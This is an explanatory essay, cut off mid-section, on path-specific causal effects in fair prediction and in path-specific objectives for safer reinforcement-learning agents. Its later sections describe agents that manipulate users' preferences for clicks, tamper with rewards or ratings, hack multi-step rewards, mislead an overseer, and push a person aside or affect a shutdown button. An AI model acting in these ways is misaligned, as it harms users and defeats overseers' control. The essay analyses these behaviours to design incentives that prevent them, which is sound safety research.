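# Path-specific fairness for predictors and path-specific objectives for agents: where the analogy holds and where it fails

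## Path-specific effects and their use in fair prediction

A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's effect on another that travels along chosen causal paths, with all other paths held at a reference value. The idea belongs to mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how causes produce their effects. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin for them, a doctor may want to know how much of the drug's benefit comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin.

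AI fairness researchers have adopted this idea to stop a sensitive attribute (a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, whose influence on a decision is restricted) from influencing a prediction along routes that people judge unfair. Researchers working on safe agents use the same mathematics to stop an agent from pursuing its goal by influencing things it should not use as a means, such as a person's preferences. The fairness use is older and has a larger literature, so it comes first.

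### Structural causal models

Both uses start from a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each is a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version, a triple ⟨U, V, F⟩. U contains the background variables, which factors outside the model determine, V contains the variables that the model explains, and F contains one function for each variable in V. A probability distribution over U makes the whole system random. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

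The example throughout is a small model of a company that rates job applicants. S is the applicant's sex (1 for men, 0 for women, each with probability one half), M is their score on an entrance test, and Y is the company's rating.

- M = 2S + noise
- Y = 3S + 4M + noise

The two noise terms stand for everything else that differs between applicants. They are independent of each other and of S, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The graph has the arrows S → M, M → Y and S → Y, so sex affects the rating both directly and through the test. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) opens with a linear model of the same structure.

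An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. If S is set to 0 for everybody, the average rating is 0. If S is set to 1, the average score rises to 2, so the average rating becomes 3 + 4 × 2 = 11. The total effect of S on Y is therefore 11.

In this model, comparing men and women in the data would also give 11, because nothing else influences S. This agreement doesn't hold in general. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) gives an example where the comparison and the causal effect differ. In its invented dataset, employers hire 5.95% of people with a prior conviction and 5.15% of people without one, which suggests no discrimination against people with convictions, or even a slight preference for them. But nearly all the people with convictions are men, nearly all the others are women, and the employers hire men more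 readily. If convictions had been assigned at random, the hiring rates would have been 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without, an effect that a fairness measure based only on correlations misses entirely.

### Nested counterfactuals and Pearl's definition

The total effect of 11 mixes both routes, but a discrimination case usually concerns only one. A US appeals court ruled in 1996 that the central question is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Taken literally, this means changing the applicant's sex but keeping the original test score, even though the score would also have been different if the applicant had been of the other sex.

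A nested counterfactual is the value a variable would take if one cause were set to one value while another cause took the value it would have had under a different setting of the first. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the rating an applicant would get as a man with the test score he would have had as a woman. Suppose an applicant's noise terms are u for the score and v for the rating.

- Y(0) = 4u + v
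- Y(1, M(0)) = 3 + 4u + v
- Y(0, M(1)) = 8 + 4u + v
- Y(1) = 11 + 4u + v

The rating changes by 3 from the first line to the second, which is the direct effect, and by 8 from the first line to the third, which is the effect through the test. These two effects add up to the total effect.

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the first formal version of a path-specific effect to a 1992 paper by the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, which called it the "pure direct effect". The computer scientist Judea Pearl adopted their definition in a 2001 conference paper, *Direct and Indirect Effects*, where he renamed it the "natural" direct effect and extended the idea to arbitrary sets of paths. The paper later went online as Pearl (2013).

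The natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value it would take for each individual without the treatment, whereas the older "controlled" direct effect holds it at the same fixed value for everybody. The two agree in a linear model but can differ in others. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in the presence of aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if aspirin is held at a positive dose, because the drug then works. The natural version is also preferable because the controlled one has no counterpart for indirect effects. Holding a variable fixed cannot block only the arrow from S to Y.

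Adding 3 and 8 to get the total effect also depends on the model being linear. Suppose the rating also includes a term S × M, so that the company gives men more credit for each point on the test. The total effect becomes 13 on average, while the direct effect is still 3 and the effect through the test, measured from the women's baseline, is still 8. The remaining 2 comes from the two routes acting together. Pearl's general rule is that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from 1 back to 0, which here gives 3 − (−10) = 13. So in a nonlinear model like this one, the effect through M is 8 or 10 depending on the reference value, and anyone who reports it has to say which value they used.

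For the general case, Pearl starts from a graph and a chosen set g of its arrows, which make up the paths of interest. Each variable's function then takes the current values of the causes whose arrows into that variable lie in g. For its other causes, it takes the values they would have had with the source variable at its reference level. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the source variable in this modified model. Pearl describes this as deactivating paths instead of fixing variables, and argues that it matches many real policy questions. For example, a drug maker who wants to eliminate headaches as a side effect plans to cut the arrow from drug to headache, not to set everyone's headaches to zero, since people also get headaches for other reasons.

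Nobody ever observes Y(1, M(0)), because no applicant is a man with the test score he would have had as a woman. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate this kind of mixed case with smoking. Suppose smoke causes lung cancer and nicotine harms health by other routes. Then a person who wears a nicotine patch is the mixed case, exposed to the nicotine but not the smoke. Where a cause splits into parts like this, an experiment could in principle create the mixed case. It is much less clear whether sex or race splits in the same way, though the well-known experiments that send out identical résumés under different names come fairly close, because the name stands in for race at the moment of decision and leaves the qualifications unchanged.

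Without such an experiment the analyst has to compute the effect from ordinary data, and this takes assumptions. If no hidden common causes disturb the arrows in the example, the average direct effect equals

- the sum over all scores m of [E(Y | S=1, M=m) − E(Y | S=0, M=m)] × P(M=m | S=0).

The formula takes the gap between men and women with the same score and averages it over the scores that women actually have. The gap is 3 at every score, so the answer is 3. Statisticians call an effect identifiable when such a formula exists. Many path-specific effects are not identifiable. Pearl gives an example with two mediators where the effect is not identifiable even when all the noise terms are independent, because one mediator would have to take two values at once. Later work calls such a variable a recanting witness.

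### Which part of the effect is unfair

Data alone cannot establish whether the 3 or the 8 in the equations is discrimination. That depends on what M measures and what the job is. If M measures strength and the job is in construction, most people will accept the path through the test and object only to the direct arrow, so the unfair part is 3. If the job is in accounting, a strength test should not affect selection, so the 8 is unfair as well. Someone might even defend the direct arrow and object only to the test. Nabi and Shpitser use the same pair of jobs and call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue".

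The classic real case is graduate admission at Berkeley. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, work with records of 4,526 applicants, of whom the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. Within departments the gap disappears: women applied more often to departments that turn most people away. Sex affects admission, then, but only through the choice of department, and Chiappa and Gillam regard that route as fair. (Somebody who thinks that schools push girls away from certain subjects may well disagree, and the data would not settle the quarrel.)

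US employment law makes a similar distinction. Plečko and Bareinboim cite the doctrine of business necessity, under which an employer may sometimes use a variable that correlates with a protected characteristic if the business needs it. A rule that requires equal average predictions for men and women doesn't allow this exception, because it treats all 11 points of the effect as unfair.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness when every path from the sensitive attribute to the decision counts as unfair. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person be the same as it would have been if their sensitive attribute had been different, with all the consequences of that difference included. A later section treats counterfactual fairness as a property of an agent's incentives.

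### Nabi and Shpitser's method

If the company trains a machine-learning model on its past decisions to predict its ratings, an accurate model will reproduce the unfair effect in those decisions. Nabi and Shpitser proposed a four-step method to avoid this.

People first name the unfair paths. The analyst then writes the effect along those paths as a function of the observed data, using a formula like the one above. If no such formula exists, the method cannot continue. Otherwise, the analyst looks for a "fair world", which is the distribution closest to the observed one among all those in which the effect is zero or within a set tolerance. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, the search is maximum-likelihood fitting with a constraint on the effect. The analyst then makes all predictions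 from the fair world rather than the observed distribution.

The running example shows a difficulty with that last step. If the path through the test is the unfair one, its effect is the product 2 × 4, so one of the two arrows must be removed to make it zero. Cutting S → M disturbs the distribution less than cutting M → Y, so in the closest fair world men's and women's scores follow the same distribution, with mean 1, and the rating is still 3S + 4M.

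For a new applicant, a man with a score of 3.5, the fair-world formula predicts 3 + 14 = 17, the same as the unfair model. This is because his score comes from the real world, where being a man added 2 points to it. New cases always come from this real-world distribution, so a guarantee that holds in the fair world does not cover them.

Nabi and Shpitser therefore don't use the score. They think there is no unique answer to what this man would have scored in the fair world, so they average over the scores that people have there. Every man gets 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 and every woman gets 4. The gap between the sexes falls from 11 to 3, which is the direct effect that the company chose to allow. However, an excellent test result no longer helps anyone. They accept this openly because, they argue, using the information "as effectively as possible" is what made the original model discriminate.

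Their best-known test used data on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained two years of records from Broward County, Florida, covering more than 11,000 people. Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending from race, prior convictions, age and gender. They treated the path from race through prior convictions as fair "for illustration" and treated only the direct path from race to reoffending as unfair.

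| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 67.8% |
| Race dropped from the outcome model | 64.0% |
| Direct effect constrained | 66.4% |

They measured the direct effect as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. The unconstrained model had a direct effect of 1.3, and the constraint kept it between 0.95 and 1.05. They also examined how much the commercial COMPAS score itself depended on race. The vendor, Northpointe, kept its model secret, so they approximated it and found a direct effect of 2.1.

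These results are from 2018 and use one county's data. The accuracies measure agreement with what was recorded in the real, unfair world, so a drop does not by itself mean a worse model. The paper calls the 2.1 a "best guess". COMPAS also draws on family history and social status, which the paper's graph leaves out, so any influence of race through those inputs would show up in the analysis as a direct effect. The constrained model probably beat the one without race because it still contains race. The constraint limits an average effect, so race can still influence individual predictions as long as the increases and decreases cancel out.

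Dropping the sensitive attribute is not enough to remove discrimination. Their second test used the Adult dataset of about 49,000 people to predict high income without the direct effect of sex or its effect through marital status. That combined effect had an odds ratio of 3.16. Leaving sex out kept accuracy at 82%, the same as the full model, but did not remove the discrimination as they defined it, because marital status still carried part of the effect into the prediction. Their constraint removed it but lowered accuracy to 72%.

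The method also depends on the accuracy of the model used to measure the effect. In a simulation with a direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately fitted a wrong equation for the outcome and constrained the effect to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The effect met the constraint under that equation, but it was 3.07 when they measured it again with an estimator robust to that kind of error.

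### Correcting the person's features

Ten points is a large loss of accuracy, and Chiappa and Gillam, then at DeepMind, thought most of it was unnecessary. They call a decision fair to an individual if that person would have received the same decision had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. So they keep the applicant's score but correct it for the attribute's influence along those paths.

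The correction starts by working out an applicant's noise term from his score. The man with a score of 3.5 has S = 1, and his score is 2S + noise, so his noise term is 1.5. This is the part of his score that doesn't depend on his sex. Setting S to the baseline value 0 on the arrow into M only, while keeping his noise term, gives a corrected score of 1.5. The direct arrow is still allowed, so S stays at 1 there and the prediction is 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 9. The table compares him with a weaker male applicant and with a woman who has the same noise term.

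| Applicant | Ordinary prediction | Nabi and Shpitser | Chiappa and Gillam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, score 3.5 | 17 | 7 | 9 |
| Man, score 1 | 7 | 7 | −1 |
| Woman, score 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Correction subtracts 8 points, the effect through the test, from each man's score, so the two men remain 10 points apart. The first man and the woman end up 3 points apart, which is the direct effect that the company allowed. Averaging, by contrast, gives both men the same score.

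This is possible because Chiappa and Gillam answer a question that Nabi and Shpitser thought had no answer. They assume that a person's noise term is the same in both worlds, which gives each person one definite fair score. This is a strong assumption, stronger than a group average requires. Nobody can check it, because nobody sees the same person in both worlds, and two models that fit the data equally well may differ on whether it holds.

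Chiappa and Gillam also point out a practical problem. If the model leaves out part of the true equation for the score, such as a nonlinear relation between sex and age, the omitted part ends up in the noise term. The noise then depends on sex, so using it to compute the "corrected" score reintroduces the influence of sex. For realistic data, they replace the noise with hidden variables that a neural network infers from the applicant's features, and they add a penalty during training when the hidden variables differ between men and women.

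They tested this on a modified version of the Berkeley data with added direct discrimination against women. A model that used the unfair arrow reached an accuracy of 71.6%, and a model that could use only the choice of department reached 67.9%. Their method scored 67.1%, so it had removed about the right amount. On the Adult data, the result depended on when they stopped training. After 5,000 steps, before the penalty set in, fair accuracy was 81.7%, but the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between the sexes. After 15,000 steps that difference had almost gone, and accuracy was 79.4%. After 20,000 steps accuracy had fallen to 74.0%, which they describe as the level of a dummy classifier. At 15,000 steps the method was clearly more accurate than the averaging method, which reached 72%, but choosing when to stop takes judgement.

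Researchers have since proposed more definitions of the individual kind. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) states a general form in which the analyst conditions on whatever is known about the person. Conditioning on more information brings the criterion closer to a guarantee for one individual but makes it harder to compute from data.

### Methods since 2024

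Later work has mostly kept the definitions and improved the machinery. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, replaced the numerical search of 2018 with an exact formula. For squared error it reads

- fair prediction = best prediction − effect × gradient / (variance of the gradient).

"Effect" is the size of the unfair path-specific effect. The gradient measures, for each kind of applicant, how strongly a change in that applicant's prediction would change the effect. The formula makes the largest corrections where they change the effect most, so it changes the predictions as little as possible overall. The method can also use the applicant's own score, which the 2018 version had to discard.

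If the direct path in the running example is treated as unfair, the formula corrects men's predictions very unevenly. A man with the average male score of 2 has an ordinary prediction of 11, and the correction lowers it by less than 0.01. A man with a score of −1 loses about 2.9. Because the direct effect is averaged over the scores that women have, the smallest change that brings it to zero is to cut the predictions of the few men who score like low-scoring women. About 98% of men lose less than 0.4 points and keep nearly all of their bonus of 3, even though the constraint is met exactly. Whether that counts as fair is open to doubt, and the result depends heavily on whether the constraint applies to the group average or to each person.

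Other researchers worry about the allowed paths, whose influence can grow when a forbidden path is removed. If the company judges the direct arrow unfair and refits its model without S, the weight on the test score rises from 4 to 4.75, because men score higher and the score now serves partly as a proxy for sex. The gap between the average man and the average woman is then 9.5, although the allowed path accounts for only 8. Edström and colleagues observed this effect in simulations with neural networks. When they suppressed the direct influence of a variable whose true weight was −1, the weights of two correlated variables shifted by about 0.5 each to compensate.

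Plečko and Bareinboim rule out the leak by how they define a fair predictor. The protected attribute must have no effect on the prediction along the paths judged unfair, and along every other path it must have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome. In the example, the predictor must therefore give S a weight of 0 and M a weight of 4. They also calculate how much removing the effect along each path increases the prediction error. In their linear model, where the predictor has no constant term, removing a direct effect of 3 adds 4.5 to the mean squared error and reduces the gap between the groups from 11 to 8.

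Such a predictor does not always exist. Edström and colleagues, who work with continuous attributes such as age, proved that a model can remove a direct effect and keep an allowed one intact only if the two do not interact in the real outcome. The running example meets this condition, but the version with the extra S × M term does not, because the effect of a test point on the outcome then depends on sex, and no single weight on M is accurate for both groups. For such cases they offer a training method that penalizes both leftover unfair influence and distortion of fair influence, and let the user set the balance between the two penalties.

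Researchers now apply path-specific effects in medicine. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) uses them to study treatment decisions that rely on blood-oxygen readings, and other researchers have begun to audit heart failure predictions.

### Five assumptions

All of these methods share a setup in which a fixed predictor takes data about a person and outputs a number. This setup contains five assumptions.

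1. The source variable is given and not chosen. Nobody picks an applicant's sex in order to obtain a high rating. Nabi and Shpitser even treat gender as something that nature randomises at conception, which spares them the search for hidden causes behind it.

2. The prediction does not change the world it predicts. In the graphs above no arrow leaves the prediction. A rejected applicant does not retrain, a detained defendant does not lose his job, and next year's data look like this year's. Some fairness researchers have already given this assumption up and study policies that act over several stages.

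3. The effect can be identified from data. When it cannot, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden common cause, constraining a larger bundle of paths that includes the unfair one, or falling back on bounds. The larger bundle helps only if its effect is at least as big as the unfair part, which can fail when different paths push in opposite directions. They reject the shortcut of deleting awkward arrows until a formula appears, since the result would then be fair only in a model that nobody believes.

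4. The analyst knows the graph, and it stays fixed. In practice people draw it from background knowledge, or let an algorithm infer it from data, and different algorithms may return different graphs. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) takes this seriously for heart-failure data: it breaks the effect of the protected attribute into its parts separately under each inferred graph. Even there, the graph is a description of the patients, and the predictor has no way to add an arrow to it.

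5. People outside the model decide which paths are unfair. The predictor has no stake in the decision and cannot influence it. Judges, legislators and employers can argue about the strength test for as long as they like, and the applicants' data will sit there unchanged until they finish.

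## Path-specific objectives for agents

A system that recommends articles and earns a reward for each click can earn more by showing people what they already like, or by changing what they like so that their clicks become easier to predict. Its designers want it to do only the first. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed training such a system on a different score, which counts an action's effect on the reward only along paths that don't pass through the user's preferences.

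The source variable is now an action, which the system chooses for its effects. The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to collect more reward.

### Causal influence diagrams and incentives

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with separate kinds of node for an agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity that the agent maximizes. This section uses the version from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and no arrow leaves a utility node. Every node except the decision has a function and a noise term, as in a structural causal model. Once the agent adopts a policy, the decision has a function too, so the model is an ordinary structural causal model and nested counterfactuals work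 as before.

Suppose a recommender chooses between an ordinary article (A = 0) and an inflammatory one (A = 1). Z is the user's taste for inflammatory articles, and U is the number of clicks over the following weeks.

- Z = 2A + noise
- U = −3A + 4Z + noise

This is the job-applicant model with the variables renamed and one sign reversed. Showing the inflammatory article loses 3 clicks because the user dislikes it, but it also shifts the user's taste, which adds 8. The total effect is a gain of 5 clicks, so an agent that maximizes clicks will show the article.

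An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it could change its utility by influencing X through its decision. Formally, there must be some alternative decision d for which every optimal policy satisfies

- E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here o is what the agent observes, and X(d) is the value X would have had under d. Everything else still follows the policy's actual decision. In the example the optimal action is 1, with an expected utility of 5. If the action stays at 1 but Z takes the value it would have had under action 0, expected utility falls to −3. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's taste. Everitt and colleagues point out that the quantity in this definition is Pearl's natural indirect effect of the decision on the utility through X.

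The words "through its decision" distinguish this definition from an older one, which required only that the agent would gain from being able to set the variable at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) observe in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, by the older standard, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program cannot cause it.

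Under the newer definition, a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to the utility through X. The path is necessary because, without it, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive. To show that the path is also sufficient, Everitt and colleagues take any diagram that has one and construct functions for it that produce the incentive.

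Those functions may not hold in the real environment, where the effect along the path could happen to be zero. So, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent but never that it is present. The test also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, but a designer can use it without knowing any of the numbers.

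For example, *MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method that targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent sets up an exploit early and benefits from it later. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent optimizes only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the action, which removes these incentives. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer, because the path through the approval remains.

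### Delicate state

The click reward does not include the user's preferences, but the agent still has an incentive to influence them because they affect clicks. The designers could instead reward good preferences and penalize bad ones, but then someone would have to specify which preferences are good.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate when it is both subtle and manipulable. A part is subtle when it is hard to specify a reward for, and they give five reasons why this may be hard.

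- Its values may have no proper ranking, or it may be unethical to write one down. Political opinions are the obvious case.
- A ranking may exist, but people may not trust the designers to describe it.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward. If Z is the physical device that calculates the reward, an agent that modifies the device may also switch off the penalty for modifying it.
- The law may forbid the reward. If Z is the market price of an asset, deliberately moving it may count as market manipulation.
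- The designers may leave Z out on purpose to keep roles separate. A judge may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

"Manipulable" means that deliberate influence can easily do harm. In the paper, an agent counts as deliberately influencing Z if it has an incentive over Z and influences it. This definition does not depend on what goes on inside the agent, so it covers both a lookup table and a large neural network.

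Both properties concern what happens when an agent aims at Z. Removing that aim makes the agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that behaviour aimed at something else is unlikely to harm Z. A later section discusses this condition.

### The definition and the proof

A recommender acts many times, so the two-equation example does not cover the general case. The standard model for repeated choice is the Markov decision process, in which the agent acts at each step, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Farquhar and colleagues split the state into a delicate part Z and a robust part S, and call the result a delicate Markov decision process. For the recommender, Z is the users' preferences, and S might include their loyalty to the service. The agent observes both parts before each action.

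In the general version, the action and both parts of the state can affect both parts of the next state, so an action can affect Z directly or through S. For example, it might make a user more loyal, and the extra visits might then change the user's tastes.

The path-specific objective for an action a (Definition 5.1 in the paper) has three ingredients:

- G′, the set of arrows along which effects count
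- π, a policy that fills in all later actions
- ā, a default action to compare with a

The objective is the path-specific effect, in Pearl's sense, of choosing a instead of ā on total utility along only the arrows in G′. The policy π is the one the agent currently expects to follow in future. Using π to fill in the later actions leaves a single open decision, as the definition of an instrumental control incentive requires.

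Proposition 1 then says which arrows to leave out of G′. From the current step onwards, the designer removes every arrow from an action to Z and every arrow from S to Z. The objective becomes

- score of a = U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā).

The second term is the same for every action, so it never affects which action is best. The designer therefore calculates the return as usual but gives Z the values it would have had under the default action. In the recommender example with default action 0, the inflammatory article scores −3 and the ordinary one scores 0, so the agent shows the ordinary one. The objective does not count the 8 extra clicks that were available.

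The proof first removes the arrows to Z from both actions and S. If only the arrows from actions were removed, an action could still change S, which could change Z one step later. With both kinds removed, no directed path leads from an action to Z at any time, so the graph test rules out an instrumental control incentive. The proof then applies Pearl's definition, under which a cause outside the counted arrows takes its reference value. Since no counted path leads from the action to Z, all of Z takes its reference value, which gives the formula.

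The arrows out of Z stay, so the agent can still cater to the user's preferences and respond when something else changes them.

Proposition 1 concerns the modified graph. In the real environment, the inflammatory article still changes the user's taste, which still brings clicks. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent's incentives are relative to the model in which it is optimal, and an agent that is optimal for this objective is optimal in the modified model. This seems right, but it assumes that training has produced such an agent.

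Other researchers have tried to protect preferences by penalizing an agent for changing them. In a later post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare that approach with path-specific objectives. A penalized agent still has an incentive to influence the user's preferences, because it gains by keeping them near a baseline, so it may try to stop the user from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to change or preserve the preferences. It also gives the agent no reason to break up an echo chamber, which Ward and colleagues consider a drawback.

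### Supplying the default value of Z

To calculate the score, a designer needs to know what value Z would have had under the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments in the real environment cannot in general identify the effect (discussed below). Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute the effect in simulation and suggest three ways to supply the missing values.

The most principled option is a policy baseline. The designer chooses a trustworthy policy, simulates how Z would evolve from the current state if the agent followed it, and uses the simulated values. This requires a good simulation of the whole system.

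A state baseline uses a rule for how Z tends to change by itself, instead of a policy. For example, a designer might assume that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. This can work if people know how the delicate state normally develops.

The simplest choice is a fixed state, which assumes that Z keeps its current value. It needs only a record of that value, but it becomes less accurate the more Z would have changed anyway.

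For all three, the supplied value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, because that dependence would bring the incentive back. If Z follows the agent's actual behaviour, the calculation becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. The default should also not depend on the policy being trained, since the standard convergence proofs assume that it doesn't. Within these limits, different defaults can favour different actions, as the next section shows.

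### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The delicate state is the position of a person standing on the short path beside a river. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or push the person into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
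| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. This case is simple enough that the designers could add a penalty for barging, but nobody would know how to write one for a truly delicate case. The paper uses a penalty of 11 to measure how well each agent does by the designers' real standards, and the path-specific agent does not have access to this penalty.

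With a fixed state, the path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person stays on the path. The short way then earns nothing, even if the agent barges first, because the person still counts as standing there. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

The paper also tests an agent that has a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step. Occasionally it barges by accident. At the next step the person is already in the river, so the fixed state is now "river", the short way scores 10, and the agent takes it.

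| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average after the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long way unless the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The difference between the last two averages implies that the clumsy agent barges in about one run in twenty. Farquhar and colleagues think people would often want the agent to use the opening afterwards. The accident has already happened, and an agent that still took the long way would receive the same penalty and then collect 1 instead of 10.

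That is reasonable for an isolated accident, but the objective does nothing to make accidents rarer. If the agent could choose between a route where it often stumbles into people and one where it never does, neither route's score would include the consequences for those people.

The low reward of 1 is intended. The designers need a path-specific objective because the reward function leaves out something they care about, so an agent that behaves well here has to score worse on that reward function.

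### Earlier proposals with the same structure

Several researchers had already trained agents on a counterfactual version of some part of the environment. Farquhar and colleagues show that these proposals differ mainly in which part they treat as delicate and where they get its default value.

Taylor (2016) made the most general proposal in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, crediting the original idea to Chris Olah. Suppose an agent's action affects an outcome C partly through a channel B, such as a shutdown button. Taylor's rule draws two separate actions from the agent's policy. The first determines B, and the second determines C given that B. A policy is optimal if no other choice of the second action would do better while the first still follows that policy.

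In Taylor's example the agent has four options. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the shutdown button, and it rewards shutting down if somebody does. Let p be the probability of a press under the agent's policy. The scores are then as follows.

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Shut down | 10p |
| Press the button, then shut down | 5p |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button | 10(1 − p) |
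| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9(1 − p) |

Pressing and destroying the button are never the best options, which is the purpose of the rule. But no single action is optimal. If the agent always makes paperclips, people always press the button, so p = 1 and shutting down scores higher. If it always shuts down, p = 0 and making paperclips scores higher. The only solution is to make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half, so that p = ½ and both actions score 5.

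The actual utility of this solution is 0. When the agent shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips. When it makes paperclips, people press the button and the paperclips no longer count toward utility. The score of 5 comes from pairing each action with the button state that the other action would have caused.

Repeated choices are even harder. Taylor describes a ten-step game in which people press the button after the eighth paperclip, and proposes a policy of making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, which scores 5. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that an agent facing the same chance of a press could make eight, wait to see whether the button is pressed, and score 6, so the proposed policy is not optimal.

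Another comment points out that Taylor's rule makes the agent ignore evidence about whether the button will be pressed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press the button. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, worth 3 if the button is pressed, or a staple, worth 2 if it is not. (The comment uses letters for these values.) Following the coin would earn 2.5 on average. But Taylor's rule draws the button's state separately from the coin the agent saw, so the agent always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average. One reader thought the agent was right to ignore the coin, since the coin matters only through the button. The commenter replied that a good agent should respond to signs of an approaching shutdown without trying to cause or prevent it.

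The 2022 version largely avoids both problems. Its default comes from outside the policy being trained, so the agent does not have to reach an equilibrium with its own behaviour. It also forecasts Z from the current state. If that state includes the coin, the forecast accounts for it, just as the barging agent accounts for a person already in the river.

Decoupled approval applies a related idea to the feedback that an agent learns from. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can interfere with its own ratings. At each step, the agent draws one action to take and, independently, a second action for a supervisor to rate. It learns only from that rating.

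For example, suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. In ordinary training, work receives a rating of 1 and tampering receives 10. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers a fifth of the time, the rating for each query rises by 2 points on average, whichever action the query is about. Work then averages 3 and tampering averages 2, so the agent learns to work.

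The guarantee requires that tampering change every rating by the same amount. If an agent could raise only the ratings for tampering, the method would fail. The guarantee also requires a supervisor who can judge the long-term consequences of an action. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D environment with an artificial supervisor that could do this. Standard agents learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed well on the task.

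Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline in which the default is a second draw from the agent's own policy. The delicate state is the process that produces the ratings. It is subtle because the designers cannot enforce a penalty for changing it.

Counterfactual reward, from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treats the reward function as delicate. The agent's reward comes from the function that would have existed if the agent had followed a baseline policy, so the agent gains nothing by altering the actual function. The same paper's "current reward function" method is a fixed-state version that evaluates future states with today's reward function.

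Everitt and colleagues propose something similar for recommenders in *Agent Incentives*. A designer trains a separate model of each user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks the model predicts. The agent still has an incentive to choose articles the user would like, but changing the user no longer affects its reward. The model has to predict what the original user would click. If its training data come from people who have read earlier recommendations, its predictions may include the influence the designer wanted to exclude. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict the clicks each article would receive if the system offered it alone.

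### The paper's sources

Farquhar and colleagues take their central definition from Pearl (2001) and restate it in their own notation. Their account of which path-specific effects experiments can identify comes from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005). Their closest precedent for choosing actions by such effects is in medicine, where Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) optimized treatment policies for their effects along chosen causal pathways. Farquhar and colleagues note that this work deals with a single time step and simpler graphs.

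The paper cites no research on fairness, not even Nabi and Shpitser's method for fair prediction, which was published in the same year as the medical paper. But the research group knew the fairness literature. *Agent Incentives*, which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, opens with the example of a university that wants to predict applicants' grades without treating them differently by race or gender. It cites Nabi and Shpitser's method, thanks Silvia Chiappa for feedback, and leaves for future work a criterion for when an agent has an incentive to be unfair along particular paths.

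## A given attribute and a chosen action

In the university example from *Agent Incentives*, a model predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Everitt and colleagues assume that an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, that the school affects the quality of their education, and that their education affects their grades. They also assume that gender has no effect on grades. Race is not an input to the model.

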